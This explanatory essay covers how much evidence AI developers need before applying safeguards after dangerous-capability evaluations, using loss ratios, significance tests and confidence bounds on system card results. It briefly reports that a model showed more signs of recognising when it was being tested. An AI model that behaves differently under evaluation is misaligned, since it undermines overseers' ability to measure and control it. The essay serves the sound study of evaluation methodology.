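# How sure must we be? Standards of evidence for triggering safeguards on dangerous AI capabilities

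## Evaluations, thresholds and the two ways to be wrong

Companies that build large AI models test them, usually before release, for abilities that could help someone cause mass harm, such as making a pathogen or attacking a power grid. These tests are called dangerous-capability evaluations. If the results pass a certain level, the company applies safeguards, such as filters that block harmful answers, limits on who may use the model, and stronger protection of the model's weights (the numbers produced by training, which a thief would need to run a copy). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes its original 2023 policy as a set of if-then commitments, under which a model that exceeds a capability level requires stricter safeguards.

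Test results are uncertain, so a developer has to decide how sure it must be that a model is dangerous before adding safeguards, or how sure it must be that the model is harmless before going without them.

### From a threat to a safeguard

The first threat listed by both Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is a person with modest training who wants to make a biological or chemical weapon. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) advise test designers to start from the decision that the test will inform, describe who might do what, identify the abilities that would make a critical difference to such a person, and then set the capability threshold, which is the level at which a model's ability becomes dangerous.

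OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables a novice to create a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and "counterfactual" means compared with the tools available in 2021. Uplift is the general term for how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than with the resources they already have. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar threshold for models that significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use weapons of catastrophic potential.

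Because nobody can test this directly by giving novices a model and a pathogen, OpenAI tests parts of the task. Its questions range from the first idea to the release of the agent and include how to fix failed laboratory procedures. Each automated test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI sets in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold. Reaching that score doesn't establish that the model could help people make weapons, which is what the capability threshold concerns.

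A result from October 2026 shows that whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on how evaluators score refusals. OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development that refuses fewer sensitive questions than the company's main model. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that it scored 78.3 percent on a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, against an indicative threshold of 80 percent. But the model had refused 9.4 percent of the questions, and it may have known the answers to some of them. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 85.0 percent, above the threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which describes the model's testing, also covers laboratory protocols, troubleshooting and virology.

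The trigger rule turns such results into a decision, and in OpenAI's 2025 text it relies on judgment. The scores go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, which weighs all the available evidence. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research such as laboratory studies. Company leadership then approves or rejects the recommendation. GPT-Rosalind-6 passed the line on three of four tests after the adjustment for refusals, and kept a High rating. A model at the High level needs protection against misuse before release, and security controls on its weights. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising the text.

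People disagree about how much of this a developer should settle in advance. Gekker and colleagues want experts to agree on the threshold while they design the test, so that nobody argues about it after seeing the results. Anthropic holds that AI is developing too fast for it to specify which evaluations will be decisive. A threshold set beforehand is harder to relax when a launch is waiting. But anyone writing a mechanical rule would have had to choose which of GPT-Rosalind-6's two scores to use, and to choose well they would have had to foresee the problem of refusals.

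### False positives and false negatives

Whatever the trigger rule, there are two possible decisions and two possible states of the world.

| | Real capability below the threshold | Real capability at or above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards triggered | False positive: safeguards that the model did not need | Correct |
| Safeguards not triggered | Correct | False negative: a dangerous model without the safeguards it needed |

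A false negative can give novices access to real help. A false positive makes the model refuse legitimate biologists or denies them access altogether. Gekker and colleagues add a slower harm from false positives, since people who have seen needless alarms from evaluations may no longer trust evaluations by the time a real danger appears. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a report on outside inspection of AI companies, finds the same two errors in rules that decide which companies must undergo an audit, and observes that different parties may tolerate them differently. The loss ratio, which is the loss from a false negative divided by the loss from a false positive, expresses that difference as a number.

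The table defines errors by the threshold, not by what happens afterwards. A model correctly judged to be above the threshold is a true positive even if no terrorist ever uses it, just as a smoke alarm that detects smoke is right even if the house doesn't burn down. This matters because we cannot tell which column a model belongs in just by watching what happens in the world. Years without an attack would not prove that the safeguards were unnecessary, since the safeguards may have prevented one.

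### Sampling error and proxy error

A developer can end up in the wrong cell of the table for two different reasons, and more testing helps with only one of them.

Sampling error is error in the score itself. A model may answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next, and any test contains only some of the questions its designers could have asked. More attempts and more questions reduce this error. OpenAI's 78.3 percent score uses the model's most frequent answer over 32 attempts, which removes much of the chance variation between attempts.

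Proxy error is error about what a score implies for danger in the real world. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives a simple example. If a system answers 60 percent of a standard set of cybersecurity questions correctly, statistics support a prediction of about 60 percent on further questions from that set. They don't support the same prediction for real attacks, because attackers' tasks don't come from the set.

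GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main model, with no additional training, but it scored 78.3 percent on a test where GPT-6 Astra scored 63.3 percent, as Infobae reports. GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2 percent of the questions. Making 32,000 attempts instead of 32 would measure both scores very precisely but would not close the 15-point gap, even though the two models store the same knowledge.

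The score also depends on elicitation, which is how hard testers work to bring out the most a model can do, through prompts, tools or further training. Barnett and Thiergart cite a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, exploited 5 percent of a common class of software flaws. A second team gave the same model better tools and got 71 percent on a single attempt. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that an evaluation can establish a lower bound on capability but never an upper bound. For misuse by humans, they accept that testers in principle need only be better than the attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities, but they doubt that current evaluations manage even that. OpenAI also treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound.

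Proxy error can also exaggerate the danger. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a score of about 61 percent on a virology test for which the expert baseline is 21.6 percent. But the test only measures how well questions are answered, and making a weapon also requires hands-on work, materials and a laboratory. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes two studies with different results. In one, non-experts with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, a laboratory trial with 153 participants and models from mid-2025, AI had no significant effect on whether people completed a multistage task. Both results can be true, because writing a protocol is a proxy for carrying it out, and perhaps not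 a very good one.

### Reading one result in opposite ways

An invented example illustrates the statistical terms. Suppose a test has twenty tasks, and a developer knows that a model below the capability threshold has a 50 percent chance of solving each one, while a model above it has a 70 percent chance. This assumes there is no proxy error, so every error in the example is a sampling error.

The null hypothesis is the claim that stands unless the data count strongly enough against it. Here it is that the model is below the threshold. The significance level is the highest rate at which the test may reject a true null hypothesis, conventionally often 5 percent. A model below the threshold would solve 14 or more tasks by luck 5.8 percent of the time, which is slightly too often, and 15 or more 2.1 percent of the time. The developer therefore rejects the null hypothesis and triggers safeguards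 only if the model solves 15 or more.

Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size when the effect is real. Here the power is only 42 percent, which is the chance that a model above the threshold completes at least 15 tasks. The test limits false positives to about 2 in 100 harmless models, but it misses 58 in 100 dangerous ones.

Now the model solves 12 tasks. The p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme (12 or more tasks solved) if the null hypothesis is true, is 0.25. The developer therefore does not reject the null hypothesis and applies no safeguards.

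Another developer has the same data but starts from the null hypothesis "the model is above the threshold". A dangerous model would solve 12 or fewer tasks 23 percent of the time, again far more than 5 percent, so the second developer can't reject this null hypothesis either and applies safeguards. Both developers did the arithmetic correctly, but any score from 11 to 14 leads them to opposite decisions because it is too weak as evidence to reject either null hypothesis. A longer test would narrow this range.

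The likelihood ratio does not require a starting assumption. It measures how many times more probable a result is under one hypothesis than under another. A score of exactly 12 tasks has a probability of 11.4 percent for the dangerous model and 12.0 percent for the harmless one, a ratio of 0.95, so it is almost no evidence either way. A score of 15 is about 12 times as probable for the dangerous model as for the harmless one.

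The p-value of 0.02 at 15 tasks is calculated by assuming the null hypothesis, that the model is below the threshold, so it does not mean there is a 2 percent chance that the hypothesis is true. Working out that chance also requires an estimate, made before the test, of how likely the model is to be dangerous. If the developer thought beforehand that the model had an even chance of being dangerous, the chance that it is below the threshold is now about 8 percent. If the developer had put the danger at 1 in 20, the figure is 61 percent, and the model is probably harmless despite the "significant" result.

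### Severe uncertainty

In the example, the developer only had to choose between 1 in 2 and 1 in 20. With real models, it is unclear what would justify either number. Severe uncertainty means that the evidence does not support a single probability for the outcomes that matter, so careful people can hold very different estimates without misreading the data.

Part of the uncertainty comes from the lack of a track record. Insurers can price house fires because houses burn every year. But OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm is "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it in the same way using existing tools without advanced AI, which practically guarantees that there are no past cases to count. For the related danger of AI agents that act on their own, Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that any such agent has ever started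 a biological-weapons project, and rightly does not treat this as proof of safety.

The models also change faster than anyone can study them. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. During those weeks, it found that an early variant, with the external filters switched off, refused 2.1 percent of requests for help in evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused all of them.

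A test shows only what its testers managed to elicit, and its results may become less informative as models learn to recognise tests. OpenAI found more signs of such recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor, according to passages thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Some newer tests do not yet have an indicative threshold. Turner (2026) reproduces OpenAI's account of one, a simulated laboratory exercise, in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*.

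### Four standards of evidence

There are four candidate standards of evidence for triggering safeguards, and a developer's wording often shows which one it is using. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, says "we now believe" a model reaches a threshold for cyberattacks, which is a stronger claim than the earlier assessment that it "might reach" the threshold.

In the usual significance test, the null hypothesis is that the model is below the threshold, and safeguards are triggered only if that hypothesis is rejected at the chosen significance level. This limits the rate of false positives. The rate of false negatives depends on the test's power, which may be low in a small test.

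The balance of evidence standard, which civil courts commonly use, requires that all the evidence together make a claim more likely than not. Test scores count alongside trials, expert opinion and any other relevant evidence, but someone has to decide how much weight to give each item.

The rule-out standard triggers safeguards unless the evidence clearly shows that the model is below the threshold. Its weakness is that such evidence may be unobtainable. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judges that tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. If applied strictly, the standard could therefore trigger safeguards for nearly every capable model.

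The storyline approach comes from climate science, where researchers use it to study extreme events whose probability they cannot determine. They reason from a causally consistent account of how an event unfolds, without first assigning it a probability. For the novice who wants a weapon, that means asking at which step the attempt would fail today, whether the model would get the novice past that step, and which safeguard would then stop the attempt.

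## How the costs of the two errors set the standard of proof

The four standards require very different amounts of evidence. The right amount depends on how bad each error would be, so test results alone can't determine it. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists should judge how bad the errors are themselves, and decision theorists have worked out what standard of proof follows from that judgement.

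### Who decides how much evidence is enough

Inductive risk is the chance of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, assumes that scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Someone who checks a drug for a lethal contaminant should be much surer than someone who checks belt buckles for defects. Rudner concludes that scientists make value judgements as scientists, not only as citizens. He wonders what probability the Manhattan Project physicists demanded for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they ever asked themselves the question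 in those terms.

The argument applies to significance levels. A researcher who uses a 5 percent level has accepted a certain risk of one of the two errors, even if the number came from habit or from the default in a statistics package.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejects Rudner's premise that scientists must accept or reject hypotheses. He argues that they can report a probability and let whoever has to act decide whether it is high enough. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor wants to inoculate children with it and a vet wants to inoculate pet monkeys. The same probability that the batch is clean might be enough for the vet but not for the doctor, so a scientist who only accepts or rejects the batch will give one of them the wrong answer. Always using the strictest standard doesn't solve this, because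 the vet would be told to reject a batch that is safe enough for the monkeys.

An AI developer may be choosing between a public release, access for twenty vetted laboratories, and publication of the weights. A 5 percent chance that the model is above the capability threshold could be acceptable for one of these and not for the others. An evaluation team that reports only "below the threshold" has already decided what chance is acceptable for all three.

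Rudner had anticipated this reply. A scientist who reports a probability of 5 percent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5 percent, and that also requires enough evidence. Jeffrey answers that accepting that hypothesis isn't the scientist's job either, but he admits that the point is one of the most serious difficulties for his view. It doesn't seem fatal, because an evaluator can report a range instead of a single number, and the person deciding can take the width of the range into account. But the evaluator still has to decide when to stop checking and report a result.

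A more practical problem is that value judgements enter before there is any probability to report. Douglas shows this in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* with a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin for two years. Regulators relied heavily on the study's slides of female rat livers. Pathologists re-examined the slides at least twice more, in 1980 and 1990, and counted a different number of tumours each time. In 1990 the seven pathologists disagreed so often that they settled the classification by majority vote. Counting every borderline slide as cancer will produce false positives and overly strict regulation, while counting them all as harmless will produce false negatives and lax regulation. By Douglas's account, the 1990 reading led Maine to relax its rules.

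Hiding each rat's dose from the pathologists often prevents this problem, because the errors then fall evenly on all groups. But in this study the two higher doses caused visible liver damage, so the pathologists could tell which slides came from those groups. Most of the borderline cases also came from those two groups.

Refusals pose the same problem in AI testing. GPT-Rosalind-6 had two scores, one on each side of OpenAI's line, and any probability of danger calculated from the test will depend on which score is used. Jeffrey could reasonably say that the evaluator should report both scores, and that works well for one choice. But an evaluation involves dozens of such choices (which prompts, which tools, how many attempts, who grades the answers), and nobody reports every combination. So the division of labour Jeffrey wants is worth aiming for, but evaluators can't achieve it completely.

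The dispute doesn't matter much for the trigger rule, because a developer either applies safeguards or doesn't, and Jeffrey agrees that whoever makes that decision has to weigh how bad each error would be.

### The rule when the probabilities are known

Let p be the probability, given all the evidence, that a model is at or above the capability threshold. If the developer triggers safeguards, it makes an error only when the model is below the threshold, so its expected loss is (1 − p) times the cost of a false positive. If it doesn't trigger them, its expected loss is p times the cost of a false negative. Triggering is better when

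p × (cost of a false negative) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false positive).

Dividing both sides by the cost of a false positive gives pL > 1 − p, where L, the loss ratio, is the cost of a false negative divided by the cost of a false positive. The rule is therefore to trigger safeguards when p > 1/(1 + L).

If the two errors are equally bad, L is 1 and the developer should trigger safeguards when the probability that the model has the dangerous capability is above 50 percent. If a false negative is ten times as bad as a false positive, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9 percent. If it is a hundred times as bad, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1 percent.

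"More likely than not" is therefore the best rule only when the two errors are equally bad. Suppose the loss from one false positive is 1, L is 10, and, given the evidence, the probability of danger is 30 percent. A developer following this rule would apply no safeguards, with an expected loss of 3. Applying them would have an expected loss of 0.7.

The rule can also be used to work out the loss ratio that a given standard implies. A developer that triggers safeguards unless it is 95 percent sure the model is below the threshold is acting as if L were 19. People who struggle to name a loss ratio may find it easier to say whether they agree with that one.

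The derivation counts only how much more each error costs than the correct decision. Safeguards cost something even when the model is dangerous, and they don't always prevent all the harm. Suppose a dangerous model would cause an expected loss of 100 without safeguards, and safeguards cost 1 whether or not the model is dangerous. If they prevent the whole loss, a false negative costs 100 − 1 = 99 more than the correct decision, so L is 99 and the line is 1 percent. If they prevent only half of it, L is 49 and the line is 2 percent. Weaker safeguards therefore justify a somewhat higher standard of proof, even when the harm is severe.

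### What a clean result has to show

Usually a developer has some opinion about the danger before testing, and wants to know whether a reassuring result is reassuring enough. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives the answer for red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output. It is simplest in odds, which are the probability that the model is dangerous divided by the probability that it isn't. In those terms the developer may go without safeguards only if the odds of danger after the test are at most 1/L. The odds after the test equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio of the result. The likelihood ratio must therefore be no greater than

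1/(L × prior odds of danger).

With L at 100 and even prior odds, the formula gives 1/100, so a harmless model must be at least 100 times as likely as a dangerous one to produce the clean result. The number of test prompts this takes depends on how rare the harmful output is. By Kaur's calculation, it takes 915 prompts if the output appears once in 100 prompts and about 92,000 if it appears once in 10,000. If the developer put the probability of danger at 1 in 20 before the test, the prior odds are 1 to 19 and a factor of about 5 is enough. With the same prior odds and L at only 10, the formula gives 1.9. A value above 1 means the developer needs no reassurance from the test, because its initial estimate of 5 percent was already below the 9 percent threshold.

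Two developers with identical results and identical loss ratios can therefore reach opposite decisions if they began with different priors. Kaur proposes that a laboratory reporting a clean result should also state the loss ratio and prior odds it used. Rudner similarly thought that scientists become more objective by being precise about their value judgements rather than denying that they make any.

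### Capping one error rate

The usual significance test requires neither a prior nor a loss ratio. It comes from the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who capped the rate of one error and then chose, from the tests that met the cap, the one with the lowest rate of the other error. They proved that, for two definite hypotheses, the best test rejects the null hypothesis when the likelihood ratio is high enough. Their method and the cost rule therefore rank results in the same order and differ only in where they put the cut-off.

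Somebody still has to choose which error to cap, and at what rate. Rudner cites Neyman's textbook, where the choice of which error is more important to avoid is "a subjective matter". Douglas describes the trade-off in toxicology, where a stricter significance level for a given experiment means fewer false positives but more false negatives. The only way to reduce both is to run a better experiment, which is expensive. A two-year cancer study of 200 rats, for example, cost about $3 million.

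The invented twenty-task test from the previous section (50 percent success per task for harmless models, 70 percent for dangerous ones) shows how far apart the cut-offs can be. The cost-based rows assume that, before testing, a model is as likely to be dangerous as harmless.

| Rule | Trigger safeguards at | Harmless models that get safeguards | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives capped at 5% | 15 or more solved | 2% | 58% |
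| L = 1 | 13 or more | 13% | 23% |
| False negatives capped at 5% | 11 or more | 41% | 5% |
| L = 10 | 10 or more | 59% | 2% |
| L = 100 | 7 or more | 94% | 0.03% |

If a model is as likely to be dangerous as not, the conventional test in the top row is the best choice only for someone who thinks a false positive is about 5 to 12 times as bad as a false negative. That would be a strange view of a test for help with biological weapons. But if only 1 model in 20 is dangerous, the same cut-off is best for someone who thinks a false negative is about 1.6 to 3.7 times as bad as a false positive, which is a reasonable view for a milder harm.

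In the bottom row, almost every harmless model gets safeguards, mostly because a test of twenty tasks is too short to give the confidence that L = 100 requires. With 100 tasks, a typical harmless model would solve about 50. That result is roughly 6,000 times as probable for a harmless model as for a dangerous one, so the model would pass easily.

Some statisticians and economists therefore propose choosing the significance level based on the costs of the two errors. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, objects that the fixed 5 percent level makes an artificially sharp distinction between p-values of 0.049 and 0.051. A level derived from the costs and the base rates would also have a sharp cutoff, but the cutoff would mark the point where the better decision changes. In the table, the cost-based significance level for L = 10 is 59 percent, which is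 the right level for this decision even though no journal would accept it.

### Stop, wait or go

Kaivanto, an economist at Lancaster University, applies this reasoning to the dispute between the precautionary principle and the innovation principle. Under the mild form of the precautionary principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The innovation principle is that regulators should count the benefits lost when they block something useful. Kaivanto argues that the mild versions don't conflict, because each highlights the cost of one of the two errors, and a regulator should count both.

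The model comes from signal detection theory, the study of how observers tell a signal from noise. Test scores for harmful and harmless innovations form two overlapping bell curves, and the regulator follows the rule already derived, choosing the cut-off with the lowest expected cost. The new result is that when one error is far worse than the other, the best cut-off moves so far to one side that practically no score could change the decision. The regulator should then act now and not wait for a decisive experiment, stopping the innovation if missed dangers are the worse error and allowing it if false alarms are. When the imbalance is smaller, evidence can still change the decision, and the best policy is to wait and monitor.

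The better the test separates the two groups, the more costly a missed danger must be, relative to a false alarm, before stopping at once is best. The following ratios are calculated from Kaivanto's formulas, using the tolerance in the paper's illustrations and weighting each error's cost by the probability of the situation in which it can occur. If the averages of the two curves are two standard deviations apart, a missed danger must be about 1,500 times as costly as a false alarm. At one standard deviation, the ratio is about 23. With a very poor test, where the averages are a fifth of a standard deviation apart, it is 1.75.

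With a poor test, the policy depends on the result for only a narrow range of loss ratios, so small differences of opinion about how bad each error is lead to opposite policies. Kaivanto adds that people who don't believe the science at all are in effect using a test that can't distinguish safe from dangerous, and they split into those who want to ban the technology and those who want no restrictions. Better evaluations would help even if nobody changed their values, because they widen the range of loss ratios for which the policy depends on the evidence.

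Kaivanto doubts that the model suits general-purpose AI, which has so many uses that regulators can't list the costs of an error. Kaivanto also concedes that interest groups will contest any figures. These are fair criticisms of anyone who claims to know that L is 40. They are less damaging to a threshold for one specific threat, such as novices making known pathogens, because the kinds of harm are familiar. Even there, we can expect at most an order-of-magnitude estimate of L.

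### When nobody knows the probabilities

All of this assumes that p exists. For cases of severe uncertainty, decision theorists have proposed several rules that do without it.

Maximin means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Tokson, 2024) recommends it for AI regulation when a technology creates a "nontrivial" risk of catastrophe that nobody can quantify. Tokson is responding to arguments in the newsletter *AI Snake Oil* that the state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that human extinction by AI has no precedent from which anyone could estimate its probability. Tokson replies that the separate steps towards extinction do have precedents, so an analyst can estimate the probability of each step and multiply them. But multiplying the estimates also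 multiplies their errors. If each of three estimates could be three times too high or too low, the product could be off by a factor of 27. Tokson's reply is therefore a better reason to take the risk seriously than to trust any particular estimate of it.

A trigger rule based on maximin would choose the option with the least bad worst case. Without safeguards, the worst case is a dangerous model that anybody can use, so maximin favours safeguards regardless of the test results, as long as the harm safeguards would prevent outweighs the burden they impose.

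The statistician Abraham Wald proposed a version that does use the tests. It compares whole trigger rules and picks the one with the smallest worst-case average loss. In the twenty-task test with L at 10, triggering when the model solves 11 or more tasks has an average loss of 0.41 if the model is harmless and 0.48 if it is dangerous. Moving the cut-off one task either way raises the worst-case loss, so Wald's method selects 11. The cost rule with even prior odds selects 10, which is slightly more cautious. Jeffrey objects that Wald's method treats nature as a malevolent opponent who chooses the probabilities that cause the greatest loss. He accepts that extreme caution is sometimes wise but says nobody has explained when.

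A developer can also use a set of probabilities instead of one, triggering safeguards if every value in the set is above 1/(1 + L) and not triggering them if every value is below. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites a study in which a group of sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.001 and a group of concerned experts put it at 0.25. Suppose experts disagreed that widely about whether a model was above a capability threshold. With L below 3, both groups would go without safeguards, and with L above 999, both would trigger them. Between those values the groups would disagree, and the rule wouldn't settle the decision. A cautious developer could then choose the option whose worst expected loss across the set is smaller. If the loss from unnecessary safeguards is 1 and L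 is 10, the worst expected loss is 2.5 without safeguards and just under 1 with them, so the developer triggers them.

Lohn suggests asking experts for two numbers, a Belief and a Plausibility, instead of a single probability. Suppose you have seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so your Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, and at most four do, so the Plausibility is 4/6. The gap between the two numbers is your ignorance, which a single probability such as 1/3 hides. An expert who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.25 could have a Belief of 0.25 and a Plausibility of 0.25 or, with almost no evidence in either direction, a Belief of 0.001 and a Plausibility of 0.997.

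This describes uncertainty better than a single number does, but Lohn doesn't give a rule for acting on it, and the choice of rule can decide the outcome. In one of Lohn's examples, two experts are 15 and 20 percent sure of a catastrophe and otherwise sure there won't be one. One standard method of combining their views gives a Belief and a Plausibility of 0.042 each. Another treats their disagreement as ignorance and gives a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32. If these were the results of a capability judgement and L were 10, the line would be at 9 percent, or 0.09. Under the first method, a developer would apply no safeguards. Under the second, it would apply them only if it compared Plausibility with the line instead of Belief, which is close to using the rule-out standard. Lohn acknowledges that the methods can give strange and conflicting results, and that experts may be no better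 at estimating Belief than probability.

### When the loss ratio is enormous

An obvious objection to cost-based rules is that they can leave no reason to test a model. An engineered pandemic could kill millions of people, while a false positive inconveniences some biologists. If someone concludes that L is a million, the rule triggers safeguards at a probability of one in a million, and hardly any evidence could bring the probability below that. Starting from even odds, a model that fails every task in the twenty-task test is about 27,000 times more likely to be harmless than dangerous, but with L at a million it would still get safeguards.

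Jeffrey noticed in 1956 that if success is worth a thousand times the effort, trying is rational even when the chance of success is about one in a thousand. He compared this reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which the possibility of an infinite reward justifies belief in God however unlikely God is to exist.

One reply is that nobody should use such numbers, because L compares the costs of the errors, not the worst outcomes that could follow from them. For a false negative to end in catastrophe, someone must want to misuse the model, succeed at every other step, and do so in a way the safeguards would have stopped. If a catastrophe would be a million times as bad as a false positive, and the chance of all this is 1 in 10,000, L is about 100. Kaivanto insists that costs be finite, because infinite costs make trade-offs impossible, and that the cost of a false positive include every loss, such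 as delayed medicines and any new dangers the precaution creates. When countries phased out ozone-damaging chemicals, some of the substitutes turned out to be toxic to laboratory animals. These considerations usually reduce L, but it may still be large. Irreversibility increases L. Once someone has stolen or published a model's weights, the developer can't reconsider if a better test becomes available next year, and Kaivanto counts that lost opportunity as part of the cost of a false negative.

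A developer can also adopt some safeguards without adopting all of them. Kaivanto points out that regulatory measures generally each have their own loss ratio. The same is true of safeguards, so each has its own probability threshold. Suppose a dangerous model would cause an expected loss of 1,000. Checking who users are and monitoring their requests costs 1 and prevents 300 of that loss, so the threshold is about 0.3 percent. Strict filters cost another 20 and prevent 400 more, so their threshold is 5 percent. Withholding the model costs a further 150 and prevents the remaining 300, so its threshold is 50 percent. A tiny probability can then justify user checks and monitoring but not withholding the model, which removes most of the absurdity of acting on tiny probabilities. The arithmetic assumes that the safeguards' effects add up. Kaivanto warns that they may not, in which case the developer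 has to estimate the costs of each combination separately.

That leaves dangers for which there is no real evidence. Tokson's word "nontrivial" sets a minimum standard, but Tokson relies on expert surveys rather than giving a figure. A fixed figure would be hard to justify if, as Kaivanto argues, probabilities shouldn't be judged without considering the consequences, since a chance of one in a thousand may be negligible for one harm and intolerable for another. Lohn's distinction between Plausibility and Belief offers a different kind of minimum, although Lohn doesn't propose it. If experts know nothing about a threat, its Plausibility is 1 and its Belief is 0. Before applying the loss ratio, a developer could require some positive Belief, meaning at least one piece of evidence that the model really can provide the dangerous help. This would block safeguards justified by ignorance alone,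 but it would also leave no safeguards against a real threat that nobody had yet thought to test for.

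## Significance testing on benchmarks and red-team tests

The loss ratio determines how strong a developer's evidence has to be. The easiest evidence to measure comes from repeated trials that each end in success or failure, such as attempts at a task or harmful requests that a model either answers or doesn't. Statisticians have exact methods for analyzing counts of these outcomes, and a developer can use them to build two opposite trigger rules.

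### Two rules built on confidence bounds

Suppose a developer treats a model as dangerous if its true success rate on some task is above 20 percent. The developer sees only how many attempts succeeded, so it needs to know how far the true rate could be from the observed one. The 95 percent lower confidence bound is the success rate at which a result this high or higher would occur only 5 percent of the time. At lower rates the result would be even less likely, so the developer rejects them. The upper bound works the same way, using results this low or lower to reject higher rates.

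Under the lower-bound rule, the developer triggers safeguards only if the lower bound is above the threshold. This is the usual significance test, and a model that is truly below the threshold has at most a 5 percent chance of getting safeguards. Under the upper-bound rule, the developer applies safeguards unless the upper bound is below the threshold. This is the rule-out standard in statistical form, and a model that is truly above the threshold has at most a 5 percent chance of going without safeguards.

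A real test shows how much the rules differ. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (its public report on the models' testing) includes a programming task written by METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own. The model has to write an efficient program that finds near-duplicate lines in a file, and an attempt succeeds if the program scores at least 80 percent on a measure of accuracy. Anthropic set the threshold at a 20 percent success rate. The test concerns autonomous software engineering, not weapons, but the statistics are the same.

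Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 8 of 29 attempts, or 27.6 percent, with a lower bound of 14.5 percent and an upper bound of 44.3 percent. If safeguards depended on this test alone, the lower-bound rule would not trigger them, because a model with a true success rate of exactly 20 percent would succeed at least 8 times in 21 percent of such tests. The upper-bound rule would trigger them, because the true rate could easily be 40 percent. With 29 attempts, the two rules give different answers for most of the results a developer is likely to see.

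| Successes in 29 attempts | Lower-bound rule | Upper-bound rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | No safeguards | No safeguards |
| 2 to 9 | No safeguards | Safeguards |
| 10 or more | Safeguards | Safeguards |

The lower-bound rule would also miss many models that are above the threshold. A model with a true success rate of 30 percent would reach 10 successes only 36 percent of the time.

Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 attempts, or 32.6 percent. The lower bound on that rate is about 21 percent, so both rules would trigger safeguards. Sonnet 4's lower bound would also have been about 21 percent with the same success rate over 116 attempts, so it falls short of the lower-bound rule partly because Anthropic ran fewer than that.

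A company that wants to release a model quickly has a reason to test less under the lower-bound rule and more under the upper-bound rule. Under the lower-bound rule, a single attempt can never trigger safeguards, because even a success would leave the lower bound at 5 percent. Under the upper-bound rule, the developer needs at least 14 attempts, all of them failures, before it can go without safeguards.

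### What Anthropic's system cards do

Anthropic compares scores directly with its thresholds, and none of the thresholds it gives for its biology, autonomy and cyber tests of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 refers to a confidence bound. On the duplicate-finding task, it concluded that both models were above the threshold, called the test saturated, and stopped using it to rule out the ability to do software tasks that take people two to eight hours. The upper-bound rule leads to the same conclusion. The two methods would have disagreed if a model had succeeded in 2 to 5 of 29 attempts, because its score would have been below the 20 percent threshold but the upper bound would have been above it.

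Adding confidence bounds wouldn't always change the result. On a set of 33 questions about biological weapons, Anthropic's threshold was to match or beat experts on more than 80 percent, and both models beat the experts on 17. If the questions are treated as a random sample, the upper bound is about 67 percent, so the models would stay below the threshold even under the upper-bound rule. But Anthropic considers the test unreliable because people graded the answers. The confidence bound doesn't account for grading errors.

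Two long virology tasks come closest to combining the two rules. A score below 50 percent counts towards ruling the capability out, a score above 80 percent counts towards ruling it in, and anything between requires more evaluation. On the first task, Opus 4 scored 83 percent and Sonnet 4 scored 55 percent. This scheme resembles the table above, but its middle zone is fixed, whereas one set by confidence bounds shrinks as the developer runs more attempts. If a model's true score is 65 percent, more attempts won't move it out of the fixed middle zone, and the developer has to use some other kind of evidence.

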